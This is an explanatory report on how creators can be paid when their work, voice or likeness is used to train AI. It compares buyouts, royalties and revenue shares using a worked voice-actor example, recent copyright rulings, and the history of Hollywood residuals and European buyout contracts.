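# Royalties and Buyouts as Payment for Data and Likeness Used to Train AI

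## Flat fees, royalties and what AI training changes

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, music, speech or video. Developers train it on very large collections of material, such as books, news articles, photographs, songs and recordings of actors, most of which other people made. Some companies also sell digital replicas, which are computer-generated versions of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. Many of the people whose work or likeness goes into these products want to be paid, and the types of contract they see are much older than AI. A company can pay once and owe nothing more, or it can pay a sum that grows as it uses the material or earns money from it.

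A flat fee is a fixed sum that does not depend on how much the buyer uses the work or likeness. It may cover a limited period or purpose. For example, Reddit agreed in early 2024 to let Google train its Gemini models on Reddit's content for about $60 million a year, according to the business news site Quartz. A buyout is a flat fee for all or nearly all future uses, after which the buyer owes nothing more. A voice actor who accepts $2,000 for a day of recording and signs away every later use of the recordings has taken a buyout.

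A royalty is a payment that rises with use or with the buyer's income. Under a per-use royalty, the buyer pays a set amount for each copy sold, each broadcast or each minute of synthetic speech. Under a revenue share, the buyer pays a percentage of its revenue, so the seller gains from a price rise as well as from extra use. Many contracts are hybrids that combine an upfront sum with a royalty. The upfront sum may come on top of the royalty, or it may be an advance, in which case the buyer keeps the royalties until they add up to the advance. Two hybrids with the same upfront sum and royalty rate can therefore pay quite different amounts.

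Most AI licensing deals of 2023 and 2024 set flat annual fees, mainly for training, according to Quartz, but usage-based payments and revenue shares have since become more common. Reddit has been discussing new terms with Google and OpenAI that would pay it more as its posts become more valuable to AI-generated answers.

### Risk, refusal and observation

Whether a contract is good depends first on who bears the risk. Nobody knows in advance whether a recorded voice will end up in one phone menu or in a product with a hundred million users. Under a buyout, the buyer bears that risk, since it has overpaid if the product fails and keeps the whole gain if the product succeeds. The seller bears much of the risk under a royalty. Royalties also make the seller's income depend on the buyer's business. A start-up that goes bankrupt pays nothing on the sales it never made, and a percentage of revenue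 is worth little if the company gives its product away.

Whether a contributor can refuse a bad offer depends partly on its "outside option", the economists' term for what a party has left if the talks fail. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, considers a party's position strong when it can walk away without losing much and the other side cannot. Single contributors to a training set are mostly not in that position. Vana, a start-up that pools personal data from more than a million users, told reporters that a typical individual payout was a few dollars. Its chief executive, Anna Kazlauskas, has said that her own data is not worth much by itself, while a pool of data from thousands or millions of people is. A developer loses almost nothing when one contributor refuses, so it has little reason to improve its offer. It would have more reason to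 do so if a group of contributors refused together.

A royalty also requires someone to track use, and usually only the buyer has the sales figures and server logs. Monitoring cost is what the seller must spend to find out how much the buyer used the work or likeness and to check that the payment was correct. If that cost is too high, the contract creates moral hazard, the temptation to act against a contract partner's interest when the partner cannot observe the act. The buyer could under-report use, or report it honestly but steer customers towards a voice on which it owes nothing. A buyout requires no tracking, which is a large part of its appeal to both sides.

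### A voice actor's choice

Suppose a company offers a voice actor a royalty on a new product. The royalties have a 90% chance of totalling $1,000 and a 10% chance of totalling $60,000, so their mean is 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $60,000 = $6,900. An actor who valued every dollar equally would turn down any buyout below that figure.

Most people do not value every dollar alike. The first thousand dollars may pay the rent, and the sixtieth thousand will not change much. Economists represent this with a utility function, a curve that rises more and more slowly as income grows, and a common textbook choice is the square root. On that curve the first $1,000 adds 31.6 units of utility, while the step from $59,000 to $60,000 adds about 2. The royalty's expected utility is 0.9 × √1,000 + 0.1 × √60,000, or about 52.96. The certain payment that gives the same utility is the certainty equivalent:

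(E[√x])² = 52.96² ≈ $2,800.

So a buyout of $3,000 leaves this actor better off than a royalty with a mean of $6,900. The buyout also suits the company if it is big enough to treat the royalty as one of thousands of costs and compare only the averages. The buyout is in effect expensive insurance for the actor, who gives up $3,900 on average to avoid the risk of a low royalty.

Now suppose the actor can trust the royalty statements only after paying an auditor $1,000, whatever the outcome. The mean falls by $1,000, to $5,900, but the certainty equivalent falls much further, to (0.1 × √59,000)² ≈ $590, because in nine cases out of ten the audit fee equals the entire royalty. A hybrid contract that pays $2,000 upfront plus half the original royalty, with no need for an audit, gives the actor either $2,500 or $32,000. It costs the company $5,450 on average, less than the full royalty, but is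 worth more to the actor, with a certainty equivalent of about $3,950.

| Contract | Likely outcome (90%) | Lucky outcome (10%) | Actor's mean | Certainty equivalent, no other money | Certainty equivalent, $50,000 of other money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royalty | $1,000 | $60,000 | $6,900 | $2,800 | $5,890 |
| Royalty with $1,000 audit | $0 | $59,000 | $5,900 | $590 | $4,880 |
| Buyout at $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
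| $2,000 plus half the royalty | $2,500 | $32,000 | $5,450 | $3,950 | $5,160 |

The first result, which favours the buyout, depends on treating the royalty as the only money the actor has. In the last column, the same actor has $50,000 from other sources, and the square root applies to the total. The royalty is then worth nearly $5,900, so a $3,000 buyout is a poor bargain, and even the audited royalty is worth more. A small buyout makes sense mainly for people with little other money, and a buyer who knows this can offer less.

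The utility curve also leaves out bargaining. Without an audit, the actor with no other money will accept anything above $2,800, and a company that looks only at averages will pay up to $6,900. The price within that range depends on what each side can do if they don't reach a deal.

The sums change again when contracts or dealings are repeated. Someone with a hundred independent contracts of this kind could expect about ten to pay off, and under the same square-root rule the royalties would be worth roughly $6,800 per contract, close to the mean. A union or agency that audited the company once on behalf of a hundred actors would spend $10 per actor instead of $1,000. A company that expects to come back for more recordings also risks its reputation if it cheats.

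The example also uses the same odds whichever contract the actor signs, but in practice the contract affects them. A company that owes a fee on every minute of speech has a reason to use the voice less, whereas after a buyout it pays nothing for extra use.

### What a developer could count

All of this assumes that there is some use to count. The unit is obvious for a broadcast or a printed book, but less obvious for AI training because of how developers make a model.

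Developers begin by copying files, discarding duplicates and junk, and converting the rest into a form that a computer can process. For text this means tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The judge considered this step in a lawsuit that a group of authors brought against the AI company Anthropic. According to the law firm Kilpatrick's summary of the case, the company had turned books into tokens and used them to develop its model Claude. During training, the model is given a stretch of tokens and predicts the next one. The training software compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, then shifts the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Many image generators are trained by adding random noise to pictures and having the model remove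 it, but their parameters are adjusted in much the same way.

After training, only the model's set of numbers remains. Each work slightly changed many of these numbers, and later works changed the same ones again. Models can reproduce some passages, particularly ones that occurred often in the training set, but a given book is generally not stored in any one place in the model where its use could be measured.

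A contract can still attach a price at several points in the process. Copying into the training set is the easiest to define, because a file is either in the set or not. A developer can pay once per book, image or hour of audio, or it can set up a pro-rata pool, a fund divided among contributors by a simple measure such as the number of works each supplied. However, outsiders have trouble checking the count unless they delivered the files themselves. The start-up ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search engine on about 25,000 memos, whose writers had drawn on thousands of headnotes (short statements of a legal point) from the rival service Westlaw. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that a court eventually found infringement of 2,243 headnotes. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, had to sue to get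 that count, and the court had to compare the headnotes with the memos and with the judicial opinions behind them.

Royalties could also be tied to training runs, with a fee for each model that the developer trains on the material. This would at least bring another payment when a successor model reuses the old collection. But one file may pass through training several times, and a developer may train a small model on the output of a large one. Only the developer's records show any of this.

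Revenue looks more promising as a basis for royalties because companies already keep accounts and auditors check them. The parties still have to agree on which revenue counts when a model is one feature of a search engine or an office suite. They also have to agree on how to split the total among the contributors, since revenue measures the success of the whole product and not how much each person's work improved it.

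A fee on each output would come closest to the traditional per-use royalty. It requires attribution, an estimate of how much each training work contributed to a model or to one of its outputs, which is itself a technical problem. Retrieval doesn't require this estimate, because a server can log each time a system fetches an article. Gemini, for example, can collect information from the web in real time to improve its answers (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026), and it often fetches press articles to answer questions about the news. Publishers can therefore already sell per-use access to systems that fetch their articles, whatever happens to articles used in training.

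Royalties are easier to calculate for digital replicas for a similar reason. When a customer orders ten minutes of narration in a named actor's voice, the system has to select that voice, so the order records the use. The contract can set a price per minute, per production or per sale, and nobody needs to estimate the actor's share among millions of others. No such record exists for works in a training set. If a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue set aside 1% of it for the makers of ten million works, an equal split would give each work $10 a year. A $1,000 audit to find out whether the right figure was $8 or $14 would cost far more than the difference.

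The contrast has limits. A voice replica usually runs on a model that learned from many other speakers, so part of its value comes from pooled data. The company holds the logs, which the actor may never see. And if a synthetic voice only resembles the actor's and has no name attached, attribution is again a problem.

### What each side has if the talks fail

The law determines what happens if a developer and an owner cannot agree on a price. If the developer needs permission to train on a work, the owner can refuse, so the developer must offer enough to persuade the owner to agree. If it needs no permission, it can use the work for free, and any fee it does pay will be for something else, such as clean files, regular updates or freedom from lawsuits. The law can also give creators a right to payment without a right to refuse. Belgium has such a rule for online streaming and sharing services,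 under which authors and performers who have transferred their exclusive rights to a producer keep a right to payment that they cannot waive. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), a court adviser accepts in principle that the two rights can be separated, but he objects to some details of the Belgian rule and holds that creators must remain free to allow the use without charge.

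Developers have reason to pay for training data even while the law is unsettled. Suppose a developer sees a 30% chance that the courts will require a licence for an archive, and expects to owe $20,000 if they do. It then has reason to pay up to $6,000 today to remove the risk. An owner who accepts this buyout gives up whatever a favourable ruling would have brought.

In the United States, whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted work depends on fair use, a doctrine under which courts excuse some unlicensed copying after weighing factors that include its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025. According to his own summary, which the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) reproduced, Judge William Alsup found in the authors' case against Anthropic that training on the books was fair use but keeping pirated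 copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to their market. Neither ruling gives developers general permission, because both judges indicated that different economic evidence could have changed the result (White & Case, *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI*).

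In the ROSS case, by contrast, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held on September 29, 2026 that the start-up's copying was not fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. How far the ruling applies to other AI products is uncertain. Judge Montgomery-Reeves stressed that ROSS set out to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. ROSS's search engine also returned only passages from existing judicial opinions, whereas a chatbot writes new text.

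Larger cases are pending. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is hearing about a dozen combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft, and in September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he had accepted 56 briefs from outside groups by early November. In one of them, the talent agency Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation argue that training licences are workable. A functioning market for licences makes it easier to argue that unlicensed copying costs owners money, so the contracts that companies sign now may shape the fallback for later ones. In California, a judge was still pressing Anthropic on its fair-use defence for song lyrics at a hearing in late October, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. *Where US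 Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had not settled the fair-use question as of November 5.

Some scholars would rather have Congress set a new default rule than wait for the courts to determine the current one. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, propose a "learnright", an exclusive right to license works for AI training. They expect that owners could use it to bargain for a share of revenue. It would settle who can refuse to license a work, but not how to count uses for royalties.

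A 2019 European Union directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns and trends. Owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, using machine-readable means for online material, and developers then need a licence to use the work. The Court of Justice is considering for the first time whether "mining" includes training generative models. Maciej Szpunar, one of the Court's Advocates General, who advise the judges before they rule, gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* on November 3, 2026. Szpunar (2026) treats training as a use that involves copying and concludes that the mining exception generally covers it, but he considers the question hypothetical in that case and his answer partly provisional. His opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

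An opt-out gives owners something to sell only if they can bear the losses from using it. Szpunar thinks press publishers are in a strong bargaining position with chatbot providers, because the providers need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel disputes this, citing a fact from Szpunar's own opinion: Google's bots collect pages for both its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose visibility in search, which brings in most of its readers. Google, meanwhile, can use another publisher's articles. The objection is strong for Google but much weaker for a developer that runs no search engine. It concerns fetching news more than training, but the value of a right to refuse training also depends on how much the owner can bear to lose by using it.

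Likeness falls under separate rules from copyright, which protects a recording or a photograph but not the sound of a voice or the shape of a face. In the United States, performers rely mainly on the right of publicity, which restricts unauthorised commercial use of a person's identity. It is largely state law, and its scope varies by state. European countries have their own personality rights, alongside the EU's data protection law. A company that wants to sell a replica of a named actor will usually need the actor's consent, even where it could train on the actor's recordings without it. Copyright and likeness rights often belong to different people. A studio that owns the copyright in an actor's recordings may be able to license them for training over the actor's objection but still need the actor's consent to sell a replica of their voice.

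## Fixed pay and revenue shares in Hollywood

American film companies have paid for talent with both fixed fees and revenue shares for about a century. Most actors and writers receive a fixed fee, while some stars, directors and producers also receive a share of what the film earns. Film distributors also share revenue with cinemas, and in the late 1990s they began to share it with video shops. Economists have used all these contracts to study why anyone would choose a share over a fixed sum.

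The law firm Greenberg Glusker (2019) traces Hollywood profit sharing to the 1950 western *Winchester '73*. According to *The Net Profits Puzzle* (Goldberg, 1997), Universal was short of money, so James Stewart gave up his usual $250,000 fee in return for half of the net profits. His contract defined these as the film's revenue minus twice its production cost.

Mark Weinstein's 1998 history of Hollywood profit sharing, summarised in the accounting firm GHJ's *Profit Participation Nostalgia*, dates the first shares of gross revenue to 1930. John Barrymore received 10% of the gross from the first dollar, and Al Jolson received a percentage of revenue above a fixed amount. Weinstein also examined why profit sharing spread after 1948.

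### Explanations for sharing

Stewart's contract fits what economists call the liquidity explanation, in which a producer without enough cash pays with a claim on future income. A share may also be meant to spread risk, since it moves part of the loss on a failed film from the studio to the actor. It can also encourage effort that the studio cannot easily observe or enforce, such as careful preparation or enthusiastic promotion. A star whose name sells tickets may also be able to demand part of the proceeds, regardless of the effect on risk or effort.

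Chisholm (1997), in *Profit-Sharing versus Fixed-Payment Contracts*, examined these four explanations using leading actors' film contracts from 1959 to 1989, some with a share and some with fixed pay only. The data lend some support to more than one explanation. Fixed fees rose with an actor's record in top-20 films, as the star-power explanation predicts. Risk had some influence on the fixed fee in contracts that also included a share, and the size of actors' shares seems to balance risk and effort.

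Weinstein doubted that profit shares solve the standard problem of an employer who cannot observe how hard someone works, because a director watches the actors every day. Goldberg argued that the effect of revenue shares on effort depends on timing. A screenwriter does most of the work before filming, while the studio spends heavily on advertising when the film is almost finished. If the studio has promised too much of the revenue to others by then, it has less reason to advertise. A modest share still gives the talent a reason to contain production costs and help with promotion.

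It is hard to choose between these explanations from actors' contracts alone. Stars who get a share tend to be richer, more experienced and better at selling tickets than other actors, so a link between fame and shares fits several of the explanations.

*Using Revenue Sharing to Implement Flexible Prices* (Gil and Lafontaine, 2012) studied 13,816 contracts for 510 films shown in up to 96 Spanish cinemas between January 2001 and June 2002. Every contract gave the distributor a percentage of weekly ticket revenue and no fixed fee. The percentage fell the longer the film had been out.

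Gil and Lafontaine argue that the purpose of revenue sharing is flexible pricing. Before a film opens, neither side knows what it will be worth to a particular cinema. Suppose a film is worth showing only if the cinema keeps at least €800 a week. If the cinema owes a fixed fee of €3,000 and sells only €2,000 of tickets, it will drop the film or ask for a discount. With a 50% share, it pays €1,000, keeps €1,000 and goes on showing the film. If the film takes €10,000, the distributor gets €5,000. The payment adjusts without a new negotiation, which is useful even if neither side minds risk or could work harder.

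Many of the films had already opened in the United States, so the researchers could estimate how well distributors and cinemas expected them to do in Spain. Distributors received higher shares for the more promising films, and lower shares from cinemas that had better alternatives or higher costs. If the purpose were to share risk, distributors should have taken higher shares of the riskier films, because economists usually assume that distributors tolerate risk better than cinemas do. Effort doesn't explain the pattern well either, since a distributor's effort is unlikely to matter most for a film that both sides already expect to succeed. Cinemas also had another form of insurance, because distributors were more likely to renegotiate the terms when a film disappointed.

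This result does not transfer directly to actors, because a cinema decides every week whether to keep a film, while an actor has finished the work before anyone buys a ticket. Flexible pricing would apply better to a licence that the buyer can cancel in any month.

In Gil and Lafontaine's model, the distributor also makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. Spanish distributors charged fixed fees until the 1970s, and people in the industry said they switched to revenue shares to capture money that the cinemas had been keeping. A share is most valuable to the owner of a work when the owner can set the terms, which few individual actors or authors can do.

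### Video rental and the cost of tracking

Spanish cinemas kept all the income from snacks and drinks, partly because it would have cost too much to work out which film's audience had bought them. Counting rentals at American video shops was also expensive until computers made it cheap.

In a conventional sale, a video rental shop bought each cassette for about $65 and rented it out for about $3, so it needed 22 rentals to recover the price. Demand for a new film peaked for only a few weeks, and shops could not justify buying enough tapes to meet it. *Supply Chain Coordination with Revenue-Sharing Contracts* (Cachon and Lariviere, 2005) describes how the Blockbuster chain agreed in 1998 to pay its suppliers part of its rental income, and the initial price of a tape fell to $8. A shop that kept half of each $3 rental would recover the $8 after six rentals, so it could afford to stock many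 more copies.

Mortimer (2008), in *Vertical Contracts in the Video Rental Industry*, measured the effect of revenue sharing with weekly data on 246 titles at 6,137 American shops from 1998 to mid-2000. Mortimer used a statistical model of how shops chose their contracts to compare profits with and without revenue sharing. Revenue sharing raised the profits of both distributors and shops by 10% on popular titles, and possibly by more on less popular ones, and customers also gained. Mortimer's 2002 working paper, *The Effects of Revenue-Sharing Contracts on Welfare in Vertically-Separated Markets*, covered 1,114 titles and put the gain in total profits at 3% to 6%. Distributors' rules on how many tapes a shop had to take raised distributors' profits and lowered shops' profits. All of these figures depend on the model's estimate of what a shop would have earned under a contract it did not choose,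 but both papers found that revenue sharing raised profits.

Revenue sharing had to wait for computers that could monitor millions of rentals, and only about half of the video shops had the equipment by 1998, according to *The Use of Full-line Forcing Contracts in the Video Rental Industry* (Ho, Ho and Mortimer, 2011). A company called Rentrak distributed tapes, monitored the rentals and handled the payments. Its standard offer gave the shop and the studio 45% of the rental income each and Rentrak 10%, or 30 cents on a $3 rental. Only part of Rentrak's share paid for monitoring, since it also supplied the tapes. Cachon and Lariviere suggest that monitoring costs help explain why many industries stick to simple prices even where revenue sharing would lead to better decisions.

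Revenue sharing became practical once machines recorded each transaction and one intermediary did the counting for thousands of shops. This is somewhat encouraging for creators, because orders for a named actor's synthetic voice leave a similar record.

Most of the profit gain, however, came from fixing a shortage of tapes. *Revenue Sharing and Vertical Control in the Video Rental Industry* (Dana and Spier, 2001) shows in theory that revenue sharing is valuable when competing shops must choose their stock before they know demand. Revenue sharing made extra copies cheaper for shops by replacing a high price per copy. Replacing a buyout with a royalty would have the opposite effect for an AI company.

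Shops were also better placed than most individuals to accept a share of revenue. They spread their risk over hundreds of films and, as Ho and colleagues note, could go back to buying tapes at a fixed price if the split was poor. An actor with one contract has neither advantage. Mortimer's estimates cover company profits, so they don't show whether the people who made the films earned more.

### Gross and net shares

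Payments to people with a share of net profit depended heavily on how much video income the studio counted. Paramount took in $45 million from cassettes of *Coming to America*, the 1988 Eddie Murphy comedy, but credited only $9 million to the film's account. Goldberg reports that counting 20% of video revenue was standard in such contracts.

A gross share is a percentage of the studio's receipts after only a few deductions, such as taxes. Murphy had 15% of the gross, with an $8 million fee as an advance on that share, so he would earn more than the fee once receipts passed about $53 million ($8 million ÷ 0.15). Net profit is what remains after the studio subtracts every deduction listed in the contract. The list does not follow ordinary accounting rules, and a film can make money for the studio without ever showing a net profit.

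The humorist Art Buchwald sold Paramount an option on a story outline and had a contract for 1.5% of net profits. The producer Alain Bernheim was to turn the outline into a film, but Paramount abandoned the project and then made *Coming to America* without them. A California court held that the film was based on Buchwald's outline and that Paramount had broken its contract, but by the studio's accounts the two men's share of the profits was worth nothing.

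| *Coming to America*, to the end of 1989 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Receipts credited to the film | 125 |
| Production costs, before gross shares | −47 |
| Distribution costs | −36 |
| Distribution fees | −42 |
| Gross shares of Murphy and the director, John Landis | −11 |
| Interest | −6 |
| Net profit as the contract defined it (items rounded) | about −18 |

Paramount charged a distribution fee as a percentage of receipts, on top of the actual costs of distribution. Without the fee, the film would have shown a surplus of roughly $25 million, and Buchwald's 1.5% would have been worth about $375,000. The same percentage of the gross would have been worth almost $1.9 million. Each additional dollar of receipts also increased the fees and the payments to holders of gross shares, so only about a third of it reduced the deficit. At that rate, Paramount needed about $54 million more in receipts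 before a net share paid anything.

In the second phase of the trial, the judge declared seven clauses on overhead and interest unconscionable, meaning too one-sided for a court to enforce. He later awarded $150,000 to Buchwald and $750,000 to Bernheim. The parties settled during the appeal, reportedly for $825,000, after litigation that cost an estimated $12 million. Few people with a small share could pay for such a dispute. Another California court rejected the same argument in 1994, when two producers of *Batman* sued over a 13% net share of a film that on paper had lost $20 million. That judge stressed that the producer who negotiated the deal, a former studio executive, knew how these contracts worked.

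Goldberg defends net shares. People in the industry told him that fewer than 20 of the roughly 130 major-studio films made each year paid anything to holders of net shares, but some paid well. Paramount presented evidence that it had paid more than $150 million to 89 holders over 15 years. Holders usually sign before the studio has found a star. If a star with a gross share joins later, the film's prospects improve but a net profit becomes less likely. Goldberg argues that the early signers are still better off on average. The studio also pays them something for the freedom to add a star.

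This is plausible for Bernheim, whose agent was a senior figure at the William Morris Agency, but less so for someone who takes "net profit" in its everyday sense. Goldberg also doubts that the Buchwald ruling would have changed much, because the judge did not change the distribution fee and a studio could recover its loss by raising that fee a few percentage points. The list of deductions therefore matters as much as the percentage when negotiating a revenue share.

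### How residuals arose

A residual is a further payment to a performer or writer when a company reuses a recorded production. Union contracts set the minimum terms, so actors do not have to negotiate them. Studios subtract residuals from a film's receipts before they calculate net profit, so a supporting actor can receive money from a film that officially lost millions.

The idea of paying for reuse came from broadcasting. American radio performers used to repeat live shows for a different time zone, and when recordings began to replace the second performance, their union negotiated payment for the recording. In the early 1950s the Screen Actors Guild and the writers' union won similar payments for television reruns. A rerun fills a slot that could have gone to a new programme with paid work for actors, and anyone with a television can count reruns. The early contracts covered only a limited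 number of reruns, but the actors' union removed that limit for new programmes in 1974.

A larger conflict arose because studios were selling their old cinema films to television, and most of the actors in them received nothing. The Guild, whose president was Ronald Reagan, went on strike in March 1960 and settled about six weeks later. The studios agreed to pay residuals on films made from 1960 onwards when they sold them to television. The Guild gave up its claim to residuals on films made between 1948 and 1960, and in return the studios paid a lump sum of about $2.25 million to start pension and health plans.

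The union had in effect accepted a buyout for the whole profession. Actors with small parts, or with no film that a broadcaster wanted, gained benefits they could not have obtained alone, but the stars of the 1950s lost income from their own films as a result. Nobody in 1960 could estimate the value of home video, which later earned studios a great deal of money from the same films. Mickey Rooney sued for a share of the television and video income from his old films, but a federal court in New York ruled against him in 1982 because his contracts had given the studios broad rights.

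The pension plan still exists. Under the actors' 2026 contract, it will merge with a second union plan by January 2028, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026). The Guild and a broadcasting union merged to form SAG-AFTRA in 2012.

The unions have had to renegotiate residuals with each new medium. Actors went on strike in 1980 over pay television and home video, and writers in 2007 over the internet. The unions have sometimes traded an old residual for a new one, as in 2020, when SAG-AFTRA gave up the fixed residual on newly licensed syndicated reruns for better streaming terms.

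### Streaming residuals

Earlier revenue shares and residuals depended on ticket or rental income from each film and on audience figures that others could see. Streaming provides neither, because subscribers pay for a whole catalogue and only the platform knows how many people watched each film. In both the United States and Europe, platforms often bought out the talent's share of later income. The trade publication The Ankler reports that Netflix, Amazon and Apple are now replacing these buyouts with bonuses tied to performance.

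Union contracts already required streaming residuals, but the amount did not depend on how many people watched a programme. For actors, the calculation starts from the performer's pay up to a ceiling, then applies a factor for the service's number of subscribers and a percentage for the year. A guest star hired by the week for a half-hour episode on a large service receives this for the first year under the 2023 contract, in a worked example from SAG-AFTRA's *Streaming Residuals Gains* (2023):

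- domestic residual: $3,206 × 150% × 45% = $2,164
- foreign residual: $3,206 × 90% × 45% = $1,298

A hit and a failure on the same service would both bring $3,462. The contracts began to tie pay to viewing only after the strikes of 2023. The writers' strike lasted 148 days (Writers Guild of America [WGA], 2023) and the actors' strike lasted 118 (SAG-AFTRA, *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet*, 2023). Both unions won a bonus for high-budget programmes watched by at least 20% of a service's domestic subscribers. For actors, the bonus adds 75% to the residual.

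| First-year residual on a large service | 2020 contract | 2023 contract | 2023 contract with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor hired by the day | $1,085 | $1,376 | $2,407 |
| Weekly guest star or regular, half-hour episode | $2,850 | $3,462 | $6,059 |
| Weekly guest star or regular, one-hour episode | $4,056 | $4,927 | $8,622 |

The bonus is a crude royalty. A programme that reaches 60% of subscribers earns the same bonus as one that reaches 21%, and a programme that reaches 19% earns none. The union can check a threshold more easily than a payment on every view, because it needs an exact count only for programmes near the threshold. Most of the actor's streaming residual still does not depend on the size of the audience.

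The studios also pay into a Success Bonus Distribution Fund when a programme passes the threshold. The actors' 2026 contract raises that contribution from 25% to 35% of the residuals owed to the programme's actors. Members approved the contract on June 4, according to SAGindie's *NOTICE* (2026). TheWrap also reports an average 5% increase in residuals when films and television programmes move to streaming platforms.

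Companies can turn a residual back into fixed pay by paying it in advance as part of the salary. The 2026 contract forbids this for the success bonus, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). For other residuals, advance payment cannot exceed 15% of salary for performers who earn less than $75,000 per week or episode. The $75,000 threshold rises to $80,000 for contracts signed from July 2027.

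The writers' bonus was smaller, at 50% of the residual, but rises to 75% for projects released after January 1, 2027, according to WGA (2026). Their basic streaming residuals still depend heavily on the service. Three years of residuals for a one-hour episode on Netflix or Amazon came to $87,546 before the new contract and will come to $93,895 in the contract's fourth year. On HBO Max or Peacock, the total rises from $36,478 to $38,324.

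The companies also wanted to move some risk to the writers. When a streaming drama went to free television abroad, the writer received a fixed residual of 35% of a standard rate. The companies proposed to replace it with 1.2% of revenue. Under the compromise, the payment rises or falls with revenue from the foreign sale. For a half-hour programme, the writer receives the full fixed amount if revenue is about $282,000, and half that amount if revenue is half as large. Writers bear part of the risk of a poor sale and need reliable revenue figures to check their payments. The major studios must now report foreign and domestic receipts to the union separately, and list their revenue from subscription streaming, digital rentals and pay television. The contract also funds joint audits of residuals by three unions.

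None of these formulas applies to AI training, although some uses of digital replicas earn residuals. A company that licenses writers' scripts to train a commercial generative AI system only has to notify the union in writing and, on request, hold a discussion that may cover payment. The actors' contract has a similar clause for recorded performances.

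## Buyout contracts in European film, music and publishing

Composers, directors and writers in Europe depend less on union contracts than their American colleagues do. Much of their later income comes through collecting societies, which license many creators' rights together and distribute the money. Buyouts can cut off this income, and creators' organisations have spent years asking the European Union to restrict them.

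### How a buyout replaces royalties

A screen composer in Europe usually earns money from a film in two stages, according to *Audiovisual Composers' Contracts* (2025), a report by the European Composer and Songwriter Alliance (ECSA). The producer first pays a commissioning fee, which covers months of composing and usually the cost of the studio and musicians. The composer then earns royalties for as long as anyone uses the film, sometimes for decades. Performing royalties are due when a cinema, broadcaster or streaming service plays the music to the public, and mechanical royalties when a company copies it.

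Under a full buyout, the composer gives up both kinds of royalty for a single payment. One clause quoted in the report transfers all rights "exclusively, throughout the universe, for the maximum duration of copyright protection". A partial buyout removes only some of the royalties. Some producers and broadcasters leave the royalties in place but take a share of them. They make the job conditional on a publishing contract with their own company, which receives 30% to 75% of the composer's potential royalties, often without doing a publisher's work. The publishing contract often arrives after the composer has delivered the music.

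American streaming platforms have also brought "work made for hire" clauses to Europe. Under this American doctrine, the company that commissions the music counts as its author. These contracts typically apply American law, send disputes to American courts and forbid composers from disclosing the terms. In European law the author is the person who created the work, and most countries do not let authors waive their moral rights, such as the right to be credited. ECSA (2021) argues that the platforms have adopted only the part of American practice that harms composers. American film composers who work for hire have usually kept some performing royalties, and American screenwriters and directors receive residuals.

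Directors and screenwriters mostly sign with a producer and hand over the rights for cinema, television, the internet and home video, although a screenwriter may keep the right to adapt the script for the stage. When they sign directly with a streaming platform, the contract is usually a buyout, according to *Study on contractual practices affecting the transfer of copyright and related rights* (Nunu, Mosoreanu et al., 2025), which the European Commission paid for. Book authors typically license their work to a publisher, and buyouts are less common for books.

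Some film contracts cover uses that nobody has thought of yet. A producer with such a contract might license an old recording for AI training and keep the whole fee. Belgian and Spanish law void the transfer of rights for kinds of use that were unknown when the creator signed.

### How common buyouts are

Nunu and colleagues received 747 survey responses from authors and performers across the EU. They also held 55 interviews about creators' contracts and 36 about the contracts of film and television producers. Most of the 25 in-depth interviews with creators' representatives were with collecting societies, unions and associations, and only three were with individuals.

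| Sector | Usual contract | Respondents who say their pay is never fair |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television | Broad transfer of rights to the producer, mostly for a lump sum | 33% |
| Music | Songwriters often transfer rights to publishers, and performers to record labels | 23% |
| Visual arts | Commission for a lump sum | 26% |
| Books | Licence to a publisher | 43% |
| Video games | Permanent transfer of all rights | Too few answers |

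About half of the respondents in film and television, music and visual arts said their pay was rarely fair. Respondents often complained that they had to negotiate before anyone knew what the work would be worth. Only eight music performers completed the questionnaire, so the music results are weak evidence about performers.

In film and television, 64% of respondents received a single lump sum and 30% received royalties, with some reporting both. The share who had signed buyouts may be lower than 64%, since a creator can receive a lump sum from the producer and still collect royalties through a collecting society. The survey found no clear trend in the use of lump sums. Of the people who received them, 25% said the practice had increased and 21% said it had decreased, but some seem to have misread the question as being about the size of their payments.

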